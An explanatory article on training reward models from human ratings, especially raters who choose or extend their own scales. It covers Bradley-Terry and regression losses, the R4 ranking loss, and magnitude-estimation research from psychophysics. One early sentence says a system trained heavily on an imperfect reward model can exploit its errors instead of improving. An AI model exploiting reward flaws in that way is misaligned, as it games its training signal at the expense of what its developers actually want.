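# When human raters choose and extend their own rating scales: effects on learned reward models

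## How ratings are turned into a reward model

Developers train a reward model on human judgements to predict how good an output or behaviour is, then use it to train another system. Many of those judgements are numbers. Suppose two people watch the same clip of a simulated robot arm reaching for a target and rate how well it did. One writes 3 and the other writes 7. They may disagree about the arm, or they may agree completely but be using different scales. If the first person rates from 1 to 5 and the second rates from 4 to 10, as Finnish schools do, each rating is the midpoint of its scale. The training data include both numbers but not the scales the raters used.

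In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Developers often need a reward model because they cannot write a formula for that reward, as with a backflip or a helpful answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual sequence for language models. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on answers that people wrote. They then collect human judgements of the model's own answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model to give answers that score higher on the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect, and a system trained heavily on its scores can exploit its mistakes instead of getting better.

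The reward model for text is often a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. For robots, it is usually a smaller network that assigns a reward to each moment of a clip. The clip's predicted return is the sum of these rewards, usually with later ones weighted slightly less.

### Training on comparisons

The commonest kind of judgement for language models involves no rating at all. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. To learn from such choices, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links the probability of a choice to the difference between two rewards:

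$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If the reward model gives answer A a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1, the formula uses the difference of 1 to predict that a rater will pick A about 73 per cent of the time. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. When the rater picks B, the training step moves the two rewards closer together, and over many such choices B's reward rises above A's.

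Rewards of 102 and 101 would have given the same 73 per cent probability. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so adding a constant to all of them changes nothing. Since raters compare answers to one prompt at a time, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A Bradley-Terry reward of 5 is therefore meaningful only relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

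With comparisons, the rater never has to decide what a 7 means. But White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, object that a comparison yields only one bit of information and gives the rater no way to report that A is better than B but both are bad. Comparisons were also slower in their study, where 20 people judged one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and managed about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons.

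### Training on single ratings

The simplest way to use a rating is regression. The reward model predicts a number for the item, and training reduces the squared difference between that prediction and the rater's rating. If the rating is 4, a prediction of 2.5 has a squared error of 2.25, and a prediction of 3.5 has a squared error of 0.25. The model's output is on the raters' own scale, which makes it easy to read.

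*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared regression with Bradley-Terry training on the same prompts and responses, which had both ratings and comparisons. The best version of each scored almost the same on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model ranks a good answer above a worse one, with 93.0 for regression on helpfulness ratings and 92.7 for Bradley-Terry. The regression model's scores mostly stayed within the range of the ratings, from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful), while the rewards from the group's strongest Bradley-Terry model, which they had started from the regression model, ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. The near tie therefore concerns ranking, and because every rater had used the same 0-to-4 scale with the same meanings attached, we can't infer from it how well regression works when the scales differ.

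Another approach treats the ratings as classes, such as "bad", "ok" and "good", and trains the model to sort clips into them. White and colleagues do this by rescaling the predicted returns of all rated clips to run from 0 to 1 and cutting that interval at class boundaries. The probability of class $i$, which lies between boundaries $B_i$ and $B_{i+1}$, for a clip with rescaled return $R$ is

$$Q_i = \frac{e^{-k(R - B_i)(R - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(R - B_j)(R - B_{j+1})}}$$

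where $k$ expresses how noisy the raters are. Take five classes with boundaries at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and $k = 30$. A clip with a return of 0.5 falls in the middle of the middle class, and the formula gives that class a probability of 62 per cent, its two neighbours 19 per cent each and the outer classes half a per cent each. The training penalty is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the class the rater chose.

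The method sets the boundaries according to how many clips the rater gave each rating. If a rater has called three clips bad, five ok and two good, the method sorts the ten predicted returns from lowest to highest and puts one boundary between the third and fourth and another between the eighth and ninth. White and colleagues chose this rule because people differ in how readily they give each rating. How often a rater uses a class therefore directly affects the reward the model learns.

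In *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, Wu, White and colleagues (2025) criticise the sorting approach because its penalty treats the classes as unrelated, although a 3 is closer to a 4 than to a 1. This criticism applies less to the formula above than to an ordinary classifier, because the formula's probabilities already fall with distance. For the clip at 0.5, the penalty is 1.7 for a rating one class too high and 5.3 for a rating two classes too high. Wu and colleagues add a regression term, and the combination beat sorting alone in six simulated control tasks. However, they generated synthetic ratings from fixed thresholds on the true reward, so every simulated rater had the same scale.

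### From judged quality to a number

All these methods start from the number, and the number is the end of a process in the rater's head. It helps to split that process in two. Judged quality, written $s$, is how good the rater takes an item to be, before putting a number on it. The response function is the rule by which a particular rater, at a particular time, turns judged quality into a number:

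$$y = J_{i,t}(s)$$

Here $y$ is the rating, $i$ stands for the rater and $t$ for the time.

The letter $J$ comes from the psychology of perception. In *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*, Mellers and Birnbaum (1982) had students judge how dark dot patterns were. They separated the function that turns a physical pattern into a subjective value from the function $J$ that turns the subjective value into a response. *A Change-of-Process Theory for Contextual Effects and Preference Reversals* (Mellers, Ordóñez and Birnbaum, 1992) describes $J$ as how people convert an overall impression into a response on a scale that the experimenter imposes. In the 1982 paper, $J$ has a subscript for the context, meaning the items that a rater has seen and compares the present one with. A subscript for rater and time covers this context, since each rater has seen different items and sees more of them as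 the session goes on.

The usual assumption is that $J$ preserves order, so a rater at a given time never gives a better item a lower number. $J$ can otherwise have almost any shape. Mellers and Birnbaum assume that a better item always gets a higher number, which is too strict for a scale with few steps, where a slightly better clip may well get the same rating.

Suppose judged quality, $s$, runs from 0 to 1 for the two people watching the robot arm. If the first person's response function is $1 + 4s$ and the second's is $4 + 6s$, a judged quality of 0.5 produces a 3 from the first and a 7 from the second, even though they agree about the quality. But if both use $4s + 3$, the same ratings come from judged qualities of 0 and 1, which is about as large a disagreement as possible. The two ratings alone can't show which explanation is correct. Similarly, Mellers and Birnbaum could not tell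 from ratings of single patterns whether a change of context had altered how dark the patterns seemed to students or only how the students reported it. They had to run another experiment, on differences and ratios between patterns, to find out.

### What a scale consists of

A rating scale has endpoints, a number of steps, spacing between the steps, and usually labels. Designers vary all of these. *CARE* (2026), a paper on combining scores from several language-model judges, uses datasets with human rating scales of 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100.

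A designer can leave the endpoints of a scale as numbers or tie them to examples. Mellers and Birnbaum told some of their students to call the lightest pattern 1 and the darkest 5 or 100. In the 1992 experiments, participants rated gambles from 0 to 80 after seeing the most and the least attractive gamble in the set. That scale also had labels at 20 ("slightly attractive"), 40 ("attractive") and 60 ("very attractive").

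The number of steps on a scale limits how much a rating can express. In the HelpSteer2 data, raters who had given two responses the same helpfulness score still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases. But more steps are not always better. When a researcher in White's group rated clips of a simulated running robot on scales of two to eight classes, training went better with three to seven classes than with two or eight. The test used one expert and three runs per setting, so the exact limits deserve little weight. It is still plausible, as the group suggests, that a rater with too many classes can no longer attach a clear meaning to each and becomes inconsistent.

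Spacing, the difference in judged quality between one number and the next, is the hardest part of a rating scale to see. It is not necessarily the same across the whole scale. A rater may require only a small improvement to raise a score from 2 to 3 but an extraordinary one to raise it from 9 to 10.

How much this matters depends on what information one wants from the numbers. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. For example, inches and centimetres are equally legitimate for length, as *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) puts it. Ratings carry ordinal information if they show only which item is better. Any relabelling that keeps the order is then harmless, so 1, 2, 3 could be replaced by 1, 2, 50. Ratings carry interval information if equal differences in the numbers stand for equal differences in quality,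 as with degrees Celsius for temperature. One may then add a constant or stretch the whole scale, but not stretch only part of it. Ratio information also requires a true zero, as length has. Without one, it makes no sense to call one item twice as good as another.

Regression on raw ratings assumes interval information. It treats mistaking a 2 for a 3 as equally bad as mistaking a 9 for a 10, whatever the rater meant. Wu and colleagues change the spacing by taking the logarithm of the ratings before the regression, which pushes the higher ones closer together. They do this to keep training stable, and the new spacing doesn't come from the rater. A method can also try to use only the order of the ratings. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, draw one clip from each rating class, rank the clips by predicted return, and penalise the squared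 gap between each clip's rank and its class. If the classes are 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks the clips 0, 2 and 1, the penalty is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. The penalty doesn't depend on how far apart the returns are, so long as they come in the right order.

The Bradley-Terry model uses how often raters prefer one option over another to estimate the gap in reward between them, although each comparison records only which option the rater preferred. A 73 per cent preference corresponds to a gap of 1, and an 88 per cent preference to a gap of 2. Wright makes a similar case in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* for Rasch measurement, a family of statistical models that build an interval scale from qualitative answers. Both methods get evenly spaced scales by assuming a pattern in how choices or answers vary, so the spacing is only as reliable as that assumption.

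### Who sets the scale

Most public feedback datasets use a scale fixed by the designer. A recent example from NVIDIA, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), collected judgements by over 6,400 annotators on more than 40,000 pairs of responses. Each annotator chose a number from −3 ("Response 1 is much better than Response 2") to 3 (the reverse), with a phrase describing each step. The scale has no 0, so annotators could not rate two responses as equal. A separate code, −100, marks pairs in which neither response is valid.

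The designer chooses which numbers are on the scale, but raters still decide how to use them. Annotators from one vendor, who handled the general, science and coding prompts, mostly gave judgements around −2 and 2, while those from another vendor, who handled the multilingual prompts, mostly gave judgements near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first vendor may have trained its staff to give stronger judgements, and that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the responses differed less in quality. Because each vendor handled different prompts, it is impossible to tell from the data which explanation is right.

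A designer can instead let each rater use a self-made scale, one whose numbers, endpoints or number of steps the rater chooses. In the simpler arrangement, the rater chooses a scale once, such as 0 to 9, and keeps to it. The available numbers then differ between raters but stay the same for each rater, so anyone who knows a rater's endpoints at least knows the lowest and highest ratings that rater could give.

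The freest arrangement also lets raters extend their scales by adding a value beyond the current end when they see a better or worse item. Kharyal and colleagues gave their human raters this freedom, so a rater could give −1 to a clip worse than any they had already marked 0. The range of possible numbers then depends on the rater, the time, and which clips the rater has seen. After adding −1, a rater might give a lower rating to some clips they had earlier marked 0. Fitting one model to all the numbers as if they came from one scale can therefore go wrong even with a single rater.

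## A study in which raters chose and extended their own scales

White and colleagues, who introduced rating-based reinforcement learning, gave the 20 people in their user study only two rating classes to choose from. Kharyal and colleagues, in a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, let each participant decide how many classes to use and add more along the way. Their main aim was to test a new training method, Ranked Return Regression for RL (R4), so the study compares training methods. Letting participants set their own scales was part of how the group collected its data.

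### The raters' task

Eight people took part. Seven rated clips of Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to bring its tip to a red target and keep it there. Six rated clips of Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling over, so at least five people rated both.

Participants were asked to put each clip into a rating class. They could use two or more classes, and the instructions gave 0 to 1 and 0 to 9 as examples. They could give several clips the same number, extend the scale downwards, for instance to −1, and replay a clip as often as they wanted. They were encouraged to skip any clip they felt unsure about.

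The participants had much less freedom to decide what counted as good. For Reacher, the guidance ranked behavior from best to worst: staying near the target throughout, reaching it several times, reaching it once and leaving, and never getting close or moving far too fast. For Hopper, the ranking went from falling at once (worst), through standing briefly and managing one hop, to making several hops in a row (best). This guidance should make people's judgments of quality more similar, but it doesn't specify which number to give.

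To learn the range of behaviour, participants could first rate as many practice clips as they wanted. They then rated 159 clips for Reacher or 115 for Hopper. Kharyal and colleagues had drawn these at random from an agent's whole training history, so the set included both clumsy and skilled behaviour. A Reacher clip covered a full episode of 50 time steps. Hopper clips ran for up to 200 steps but stopped early if the robot fell, so a clip's length was a clue to its quality. The session took about an hour.

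This design probably made extensions rarer than they would be in live training. A rater who has seen terrible clips during practice can leave room for them when choosing a scale. In live training, the agent keeps improving, so the rater sees the best clips after choosing a top number.

### What the ratings produced

For each participant, the researchers sampled 100 ratings per task, trained a reward model on them, and trained a new agent on the model's rewards. They did this five times to allow for chance. Each reward model used only one participant's ratings, so it didn't matter whether one participant's 4 meant the same as another's.

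The paper reports that participants used an average of 6.22 classes for Reacher and 6.57 for Hopper, with standard deviations of 2.30 and 2.26. These averages can't be exactly right for seven and six participants, because the closest possible averages are 6.14 and 6.29 for seven whole numbers and 6.50 and 6.67 for six. The figures are still accurate enough to show that people chose quite different scales when left to themselves. Participants also spread their clips very unevenly over the classes, each in their own way.

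Participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns under the task's built-in reward formula. Some of this variation must be inconsistency, but some may be legitimate, because the guidance asked for slow, controlled movement and the formula may weigh that differently.

R4 beat the older rating-based method on both tasks with human ratings. The table also includes the group's simulated results, in which a program rated each clip by comparing its true return with fixed thresholds. Higher returns are better, even when negative.

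| Source of ratings | Task | Final return, R4 | Final return, older method | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Reacher | −27.7 | −44.6 | 0.005 |
| People | Hopper | 1,410 | 724 | 0.006 |
| Simulated | Reacher | −19.9 | −39.1 | 0.04 |
| Simulated | Inverted Double Pendulum | 9,212 | 8,486 | 0.31 |
| Simulated | Half Cheetah | 3,638 | 1,746 | 0.07 |

The Reacher result is less impressive than the gap suggests. The clips participants rated had an average return of −13.3, and the worst had −45.0. If the paper calculated the agents' returns the same way, the agents trained with R4 did worse than the average clip, and those trained with the older method did about as badly as the worst one. The test statistics are consistent with five results per method for Reacher and six for Hopper, so the Reacher test doesn't seem to have counted the seven participants separately.

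Kharyal and colleagues report that participants found rating easy and not stressful. They measured this with the NASA TLX, a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task is, but introduced it partway through the study, so the first three of the eight participants didn't fill it in. Seven of the eight worked in computing, three of them in reinforcement learning.

No group rated the same clips on a fixed scale, so the study does not show whether a scale of 0 to 4, for example, would have produced more useful ratings or been easier for participants to use. Both training methods used ratings from self-made scales, so R4's better results are evidence that its loss works better with such ratings.

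### How the loss works

R4 uses a participant's numbers only to put the clips into ordered classes, which the program numbers from 0 for the worst to $n-1$ for the best. Its penalty, the ranking mean squared error, averages the squared gaps between rank and class over one clip drawn from each class:

$$L = \frac{(\hat{R}_0 - 0)^2 + (\hat{R}_1 - 1)^2 + \dots + (\hat{R}_{n-1} - (n-1))^2}{n}$$

Here $\hat{R}_i$ is the rank of the clip from class $i$ when the program sorts the drawn clips by predicted return.

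Suppose a participant has used three classes. The reward model predicts returns of 1.2 for the clip from class 0, 1.0 for the clip from class 1 and 3.0 for the clip from class 2, so it puts the clips from classes 0 and 1 in the wrong order. The three clips' ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and the penalty is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67.

Training can't use this penalty as it stands. A neural network learns through many small changes that each reduce the penalty a little, but raising the second return from 1.0 to 1.1 changes no rank. *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (Teboul and Djolonga, 2020) explains that the derivatives of ranking are either zero or undefined. It instead uses soft ranks, which can take values between whole numbers when items are close together. A strength setting determines how close they have to be. In an example from *fast soft sort*, the software for this method, the values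 5, 1 and 2 get ranks of 3, 1.25 and 1.75 at a strength of 2, but 3, 1 and 2 at a strength of 1.

R4 used a strength of 1. With ranks counted from 0, this gives the three clips in the example soft ranks of 0.6, 0.4 and 2, so the penalty is (0.36 + 0.36 + 0)/3 = 0.24. The two lower clips differ by 0.2 in both return and rank. If training changes their returns to 1.0 and 1.2, their ranks become 0.4 and 0.6 and the penalty falls to 0.11. The penalty reaches zero when the returns are in the right order and at least 1 apart, as with 0.6 and 1.6.

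Beyond that distance, the soft ranks are exact and stop responding to small changes. This is harmless when the order is right, but if the model had placed the clip from class 0 more than 1 above the clip from class 1, with the third clip well clear of both, this draw would provide no gradient for training, even though the penalty was large. The choice of strength therefore matters. In a test on one simulated task, 83 per cent of runs with strengths between 0.065 and 1 produced a successful agent.

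### Why it needs no class boundaries

The older method has to locate each class within the range of predicted returns, and its penalty pulls each clip's predicted return towards the middle of its class's interval. R4 never draws two clips with the same rating for the same comparison, so their predicted returns can differ freely as long as both stay above those of lower classes and below those of higher classes.

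Kharyal and colleagues describe the boundaries as extra settings that a developer has to specify. That overstates the burden a little, since White and colleagues calculate them from how many clips the rater put in each class. The stronger argument against the older method is that it is sensitive to the number of classes. In simulations by White's group, a walking robot learned better with more classes and a four-legged one with fewer. When Kharyal's group varied the number on Reacher, R4's results stayed much the same while the older method's changed considerably. R4's stability is useful if each rater picks a different number of classes.

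Boundaries are useful, though, for modeling the response function explicitly. *MAVRL* (2026), which learns from several kinds of feedback at once, does this by treating a rating as the result of comparing a clip's hidden quality with a series of boundaries, or cutpoints, that need not be evenly spaced. R4 avoids having to model the response function, so it learns nothing about it.

### What the theorem proves and assumes

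The paper's main theorem is that a reward function minimises the loss if and only if it gives every clip in a higher class a higher return than every clip in a lower class. The authors call the solution set complete because it includes every such function and minimal because it includes no others.

If a reward function orders all the classes correctly, then in every draw the clip from class 0 has rank 0, the clip from class 1 has rank 1, and so on, so the penalty is zero. Conversely, if the penalty is zero in every possible draw, then every clip's rank equals its class, and the returns in each draw are in the right order. Any two clips from different classes can appear in the same draw, so all such pairs are ordered correctly.

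The theorem assumes that a fixed reward function underlies the ratings and that the reward model is flexible enough to represent it. It also assumes that the rater divides the range of true returns into classes and always puts a clip in the class that contains its return. Finally, it assumes exact ranks. Gradient training can't use these, so another theorem allows each rank to be off by a limited amount. The limit shrinks as classes are added, from 0.45 with three classes to 0.31 with ten.

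With self-made scales, the doubtful assumption is the one about how the rater assigns classes. It rules out slips, and it rules out any change in the response function that would put equally good clips in different classes. Kharyal and colleagues deal with slips in an appendix. If a clip has rank $\hat{R}$ and its rating $c$ varies randomly around an average $\mu$, the expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{R} - c)^2\right] = (\hat{R} - \mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(c)$$

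The variance doesn't depend on the reward model, so training moves each rank towards the clip's average rating. The order is correct if better clips get higher ratings on average. The derivation ignores the randomness of clip sampling, but the general idea is supported by a simulation in which the group randomly moved a share of the ratings up or down by one class. R4 with 80 per cent of the ratings moved did about as well as the older method with 10 per cent moved. Random errors like these largely cancel out, but a rater who becomes steadily stricter makes errors in one direction, which neither the derivation nor the simulation covers.

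The theorem also doesn't cover the spacing between returns. Three classes are in the correct order whether their returns are 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 100. Suppose an agent must choose between the middle result for certain and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of the best result and otherwise the worst. With the first set of returns, the gamble has an expected return of 0.8, less than the certain 1, so the agent should decline it. With the second, the expected return is 40, so the agent should take it. A participant who kept the top number for something extraordinary has no way to convey that to R4.

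### What an extension does to the loss

The loss matches ranks with classes numbered from 0, so the classes must be renumbered when a participant extends the scale at the bottom. For example, if a participant has used 0, 1 and 2 and then rates a very bad clip −1, the classes −1, 0, 1 and 2 become 0, 1, 2 and 3.

Extending the scale at the bottom does no harm if the old ratings keep their meaning. The order of the old clips doesn't change, so a reward function that got it right only has to give the dreadful clip the lowest return as well. Forgetting to renumber the ratings would also be harmless here. Correctly ordered clips would have ranks of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and ratings of −1, 0, 1 and 2, which makes the penalty 1 instead of 0. The penalty for every other order would also rise by 1, so the best order wouldn't change. An extension at the top needs no renumbering.

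Regression on the raw numbers also works with a −1, provided the rater means it to be one step below 0. R4 doesn't require this, because a −1 and a −50 would give the same result after renumbering.

Extending the scale causes a problem if it changes how the participant uses the older numbers. For example, the participant might rate one clip 0 before the extension and another, which they consider equally poor, −1 after it. R4 would then train the reward model to give the first clip a higher return. Renumbering the ratings can't fix this because it preserves their order.

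### The weight of a rare rating

An extension usually creates a class with a single clip in it, and R4 gives that clip a lot of weight. This is an inference from the algorithm, since Kharyal and colleagues don't measure the effect. For each update of the reward model, R4 makes 64 draws, each with one clip from every class. If 100 ratings fall into five classes with 1, 9, 20, 30 and 40 clips, the lone clip appears in all 64 draws, while a clip in the largest class appears 1.6 times on average. The lone clip therefore supplies a fifth of the terms in the loss, although it is only 1% of the ratings.

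Drawing clips this way helps prevent a few common ratings from dominating the training. White and colleagues list this imbalance as a weakness of their method, which counts every clip once. Rare clips may also be the most informative ones, such as the only successful backflip in the set. But a participant may press the wrong key, or add −1 in a moment of irritation and never use it again. R4 then pushes that clip's return below all the others in every draw.

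If a participant rated all 159 Reacher clips and gave only one of them −1, sampling 100 clips for training had a 37 per cent chance of leaving out that clip, and the extension with it. For Hopper the chance was 13 per cent. The simulated experiments on fixed sets of clips don't indicate how much any of this matters, because the group balanced those sets to have the same number of clips in every class.

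### Changing classes in simulation

The only experiments in which the scale demonstrably changed during training replaced the human rater with a program. An agent learned one of six movement tasks while the program periodically rated its latest attempts. For the first 40 ratings in one walking task, the program used 16 classes, eight of them for returns below 100, so that it could tell very poor attempts apart. It then merged classes until ten were left, with only three for returns below 100. The program also added a new class when an attempt fell outside the range seen so far. Kharyal and colleagues liken these changes to response shift, a change in people's internal standards that researchers have studied in cancer patients.

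The likeness is limited because the program applied thresholds that the researchers had fixed in advance. A return of 350 always fell between 300 and 400, regardless of what came before it. Adding classes never changed the meaning of existing ones, and merging classes only made them coarser. Extending a scale is harmless under these conditions anyway.

R4 learned faster than all four other methods in three of the six tasks and ended with higher returns than all of them in four. In one running task its final return was 748, compared with 111 for the older rating-based method, although in another the two were about level, at 451 and 467. But R4 also had its own schedule for requesting ratings and its own way of choosing clips. The researchers tested R4 without each of these but did not report a test without the changing classes, so the results don't show how much those classes contributed.

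### What the records show about extensions

The paper doesn't report how many of the human participants extended their scales, when they did so or in which direction. The group released the data as three files per participant for each task, containing the clips, the ratings and the true returns. Their description of the files doesn't mention times or a log of extensions, and it doesn't specify whether the ratings are in the order participants gave them.

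Some extensions might still be visible in the ratings. A participant whose ratings include a −1 but otherwise start at 0 very probably extended the scale downward. Extensions at the top are harder to spot, because a participant who chose 0 to 9 from the start and one who began with 0 to 7 and added two numbers could leave identical ratings. Even if the order of the ratings is known, a participant's first 9 might come late only because the first excellent clip came late.

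## Letting people choose their own numbers

Kharyal and colleagues' participants could extend their scales, but each number still stood for a class. Magnitude estimation has no classes or endpoints. A rater gives each item a number in proportion to how strong or good it seems, so an item that seems twice as good gets a number twice as large. If a later item seems better than all the earlier ones, the rater can give it a larger number.

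S. S. Stevens developed the method in the 1950s to measure sensations such as loudness and brightness. The experimenter often starts by assigning a number, called the modulus, to a reference item. In an example from Hanover College, the experimenter calls the first stimulus 20, and a participant who finds the next one twice as intense calls it 40.

Some experimenters set both the reference item and its number, which in effect gives people an anchor item, an example with an agreed rating. Others choose the reference item but let each person choose its number. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (Gatt and Krahmer, 2017) describes a 2012 study of this kind, in which people chose their own scales to judge the linking words in computer-written text. In the freest version, there is no reference item, and each person's first number serves as the modulus.

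### Bringing free scales together

Suppose Ada, Ben and Chloe judge the same three clips of a hopping robot, each starting from a number of their own. Two simple calculations can put their numbers on a common scale. One divides each person's numbers by that person's modulus, here the number they gave clip A. The other divides them by the geometric mean of that person's three numbers, which is the cube root of their product.

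| Rater | Numbers for clips A, B, C | Divided by the modulus | Divided by the geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10, 20, 40 | 1, 2, 4 | 0.5, 1, 2 |
| Ben | 3, 6, 12 | 1, 2, 4 | 0.5, 1, 2 |
| Chloe | 50, 200, 800 | 1, 4, 16 | 0.25, 1, 4 |

Either calculation shows that Ada and Ben agree. Chloe still differs, because her numbers quadruple from one clip to the next while theirs double. If each rater's response function is a power function of judged quality $s$,

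$$y = k_i\, s^{\beta_i}$$

then division removes the rater's unit, $k_i$, but leaves the exponent, $\beta_i$. Chloe may see larger differences between the clips, or she may just spread her numbers more widely. A researcher could also rescale the logarithms of everyone's numbers to have the same spread, but this assumes that all three see equally large differences.

Dividing by the modulus makes the results depend heavily on one rating. If Ben had carelessly given clip A a 4 instead of a 3, his other two results would have dropped by 25 per cent, from 2 and 4 to 1.5 and 3. Dividing by the geometric mean, they would have dropped by only 9 per cent, because clip A's rating is one of three in the average.

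Dividing by the geometric mean works only if people judge the same items, or at least equally good ones. If Ben had seen only clips B and C, his geometric mean would have been 8.5 and his results would have been 0.7 and 1.4. Ada's results for those clips are 1 and 2, so Ben would seem to think less of the clips than Ada does, even though they agree completely.

Neither method can handle the −1 that Kharyal's participants were free to add, since a ratio scale has nothing below zero. Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *How do you feel?*, where they measured both agreement and disagreement and counted disagreement as negative. They divided each person's numbers by that person's largest number and multiplied by 100. This keeps the ratios but makes all of a person's ratings depend on their most extreme answer. If someone whose highest number was 100 then writes 125,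 all their earlier ratings shrink by a fifth.

### Do free numbers measure sensation directly?

Ellermeier and Faulhammer (2000) distinguish researchers who collect scale values directly from observers, as Stevens did, from measurement theorists, who derive the values from simpler judgements. Regression on ratings follows Stevens's approach, while Bradley-Terry training is closer to that of the theorists.

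Stevens held that equal ratios between stimuli produce equal ratios between sensations. If making a faint light ten times as intense doubles its brightness, the same should happen with a strong light. This gives a power function like the one above, with physical intensity in place of judged quality. In some experiments Stevens let listeners choose their own modulus, and he thought these experiments gave some of the least biased results. But he then converted everyone's numbers to a common modulus, so he treated only the ratios as meaningful.

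Zwislocki and Goodman (1980), in *Absolute scaling of sensory magnitudes*, argued that the numbers people choose are meaningful in themselves. They gave people no reference and asked for a number whose size matched the loudness of a tone or the length of a line. One group heard tones from 6 to 54 decibels above the hearing threshold and another from 30 to 78. Where the ranges overlapped, the groups' average numbers were practically the same. If people had fitted a favourite set of numbers to whatever they heard, the averages would have differed. Children of five and six used the same average unit for lines as adults. They knew no fractions, so they gave 1 for the shortest lines, where adults gave fractions.

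These are averages, however. Individual units differed more than tenfold, with a geometric standard deviation of about 7. If the units follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about one person in three uses a unit more than seven times larger or smaller than the typical one. Zwislocki and Goodman report that groups of about ten people agreed to within a factor of about 2. Averaging ten such people would leave a typical error of a factor of about 1.9, so the groups' agreement is compatible with very different private scales. *What are we estimating* (2016) points out that the power law also seems to fit averages over people better than individual data.

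Foley, Cross and O'Reilly (1990), in *Pervasiveness and magnitude of context effects*, repeated the procedure with triangles of different sizes and almost the same instructions. Ten students judged the five smallest triangles first, and ten others began with five much larger ones. For the same ten triangles, the first group's numbers were on average 2.6 times as high. Foley and colleagues think that people start near the middle of the numbers they expect to use, to leave room at both ends. They also read values off the graphs of Zwislocki and Goodman, who had called this effect small, and found that the average number for an 80-decibel sound ranged from about 17 to about 80, depending on which sound people had heard first.

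The examples in the instructions can change the numbers people give. Mellers and Birnbaum had 363 students estimate how dark dot patterns were compared with a standard pattern, which was given the value 100. The sample answers went up to 300 ("3 times as dark") in one version of the instructions and up to 900 in the other. Both versions encouraged students to go beyond the examples if they wanted. With the lightest pattern as the standard, students who had seen examples up to 900 gave much higher numbers for the same patterns. Mellers and Birnbaum concluded that people's freedom to set their own range was "largely illusory". The example scales in Kharyal's instructions may have influenced participants' choices in the same way.

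Mellers and Birnbaum also checked whether the ratios multiplied as real ratios do. If pattern B is twice as dark as A, and C is three times as dark as B, then C should be six times as dark as A. Combining the answers of students with different standards implied that the darkest pattern was almost 16 times as dark as the lightest, but students who compared the two directly gave an average of only about 7.5 times. In a second experiment, where each student judged all the pairs, the ratios multiplied reasonably well. The failure seems to come from combining groups whose response functions differed. Combining feedback from raters with different reference examples could cause the same problem.

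E. C. Poulton, another critic of Stevens, had also concluded that the exponents depend heavily on how the experimenter sets up the task. Poulton wanted better procedures to remove such effects, whereas Mellers and Birnbaum see them as a normal part of judgement that a theory should predict. One such effect comes from the spacing of the items, which changed magnitude estimates much as it changed ordinary ratings.

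Birnbaum (1980), in *Comparison of Two Theories of "Ratio" and "Difference" Judgments*, questioned whether people judge ratios at all. The numbers 4 and 1 have a larger ratio than 7 and 3 but a smaller difference, so people who can judge both should rank some pairs differently when asked for ratios than when asked for differences. In data from nine experiments, the two rankings largely matched. Birnbaum proposed that people judge differences in both tasks, and that the "ratios" they report grow exponentially with the difference.

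On this account, Ada's 10, 20 and 40 mean that each clip is better than the last by the same amount. A reward model trained by regression on her raw numbers would treat the second improvement as twice as large as the first, whereas one trained on their logarithms would treat the two as equal. Under the rival theory, in which people do judge ratios, the numbers they give still differ from the ratios they perceive. With the theory's usual exponent of 1.47, "seven times" stands for a perceived ratio of about 3.8.

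### Free numbers for judging text

Linguists, notably Bard, Robertson and Sorace in 1996, took up magnitude estimation to measure how acceptable sentences sound. Lammerts and colleagues also mention its use for judging how relevant documents are, which is central to evaluating search engines. Neither acceptability nor relevance has a physical measure like decibels to check the numbers against, so researchers have mostly looked at whether raters agree with each other or whether their ratings match those made on another scale.

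Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, compared three rating formats on restaurant descriptions written by three programs. Three online workers rated each of 100 descriptions from each program. The first format was a Likert scale with six fixed steps. In the second, plain magnitude estimation, workers compared each description with a reference sentence that had a preset number. In the third, also called RankME, they also compared the three programs' descriptions directly with each other.

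The table gives the intraclass correlation when workers judged each criterion in a separate task. The correlation is close to 1 when raters' numbers for an item differ little compared with the differences between items.

| Criterion | Likert scale | Plain magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

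The free numbers did better, but the methods that used them also gave workers more text to compare against. Magnitude estimation gave them a reference sentence, and RankME showed them the other descriptions as well. When workers judged all three criteria in one task, the Likert scale had the highest agreement on informativeness, at 0.93 compared with 0.72 for RankME.

Novikova and colleagues ranked the programs again with TrueSkill, an algorithm that works from wins, losses and ties. They told it only which description in each pair had the higher number, and it produced the same ranking as before on all three criteria. The sizes of the numbers added nothing to the ranking of programs, although they might still matter for a reward model, which has to score individual outputs.

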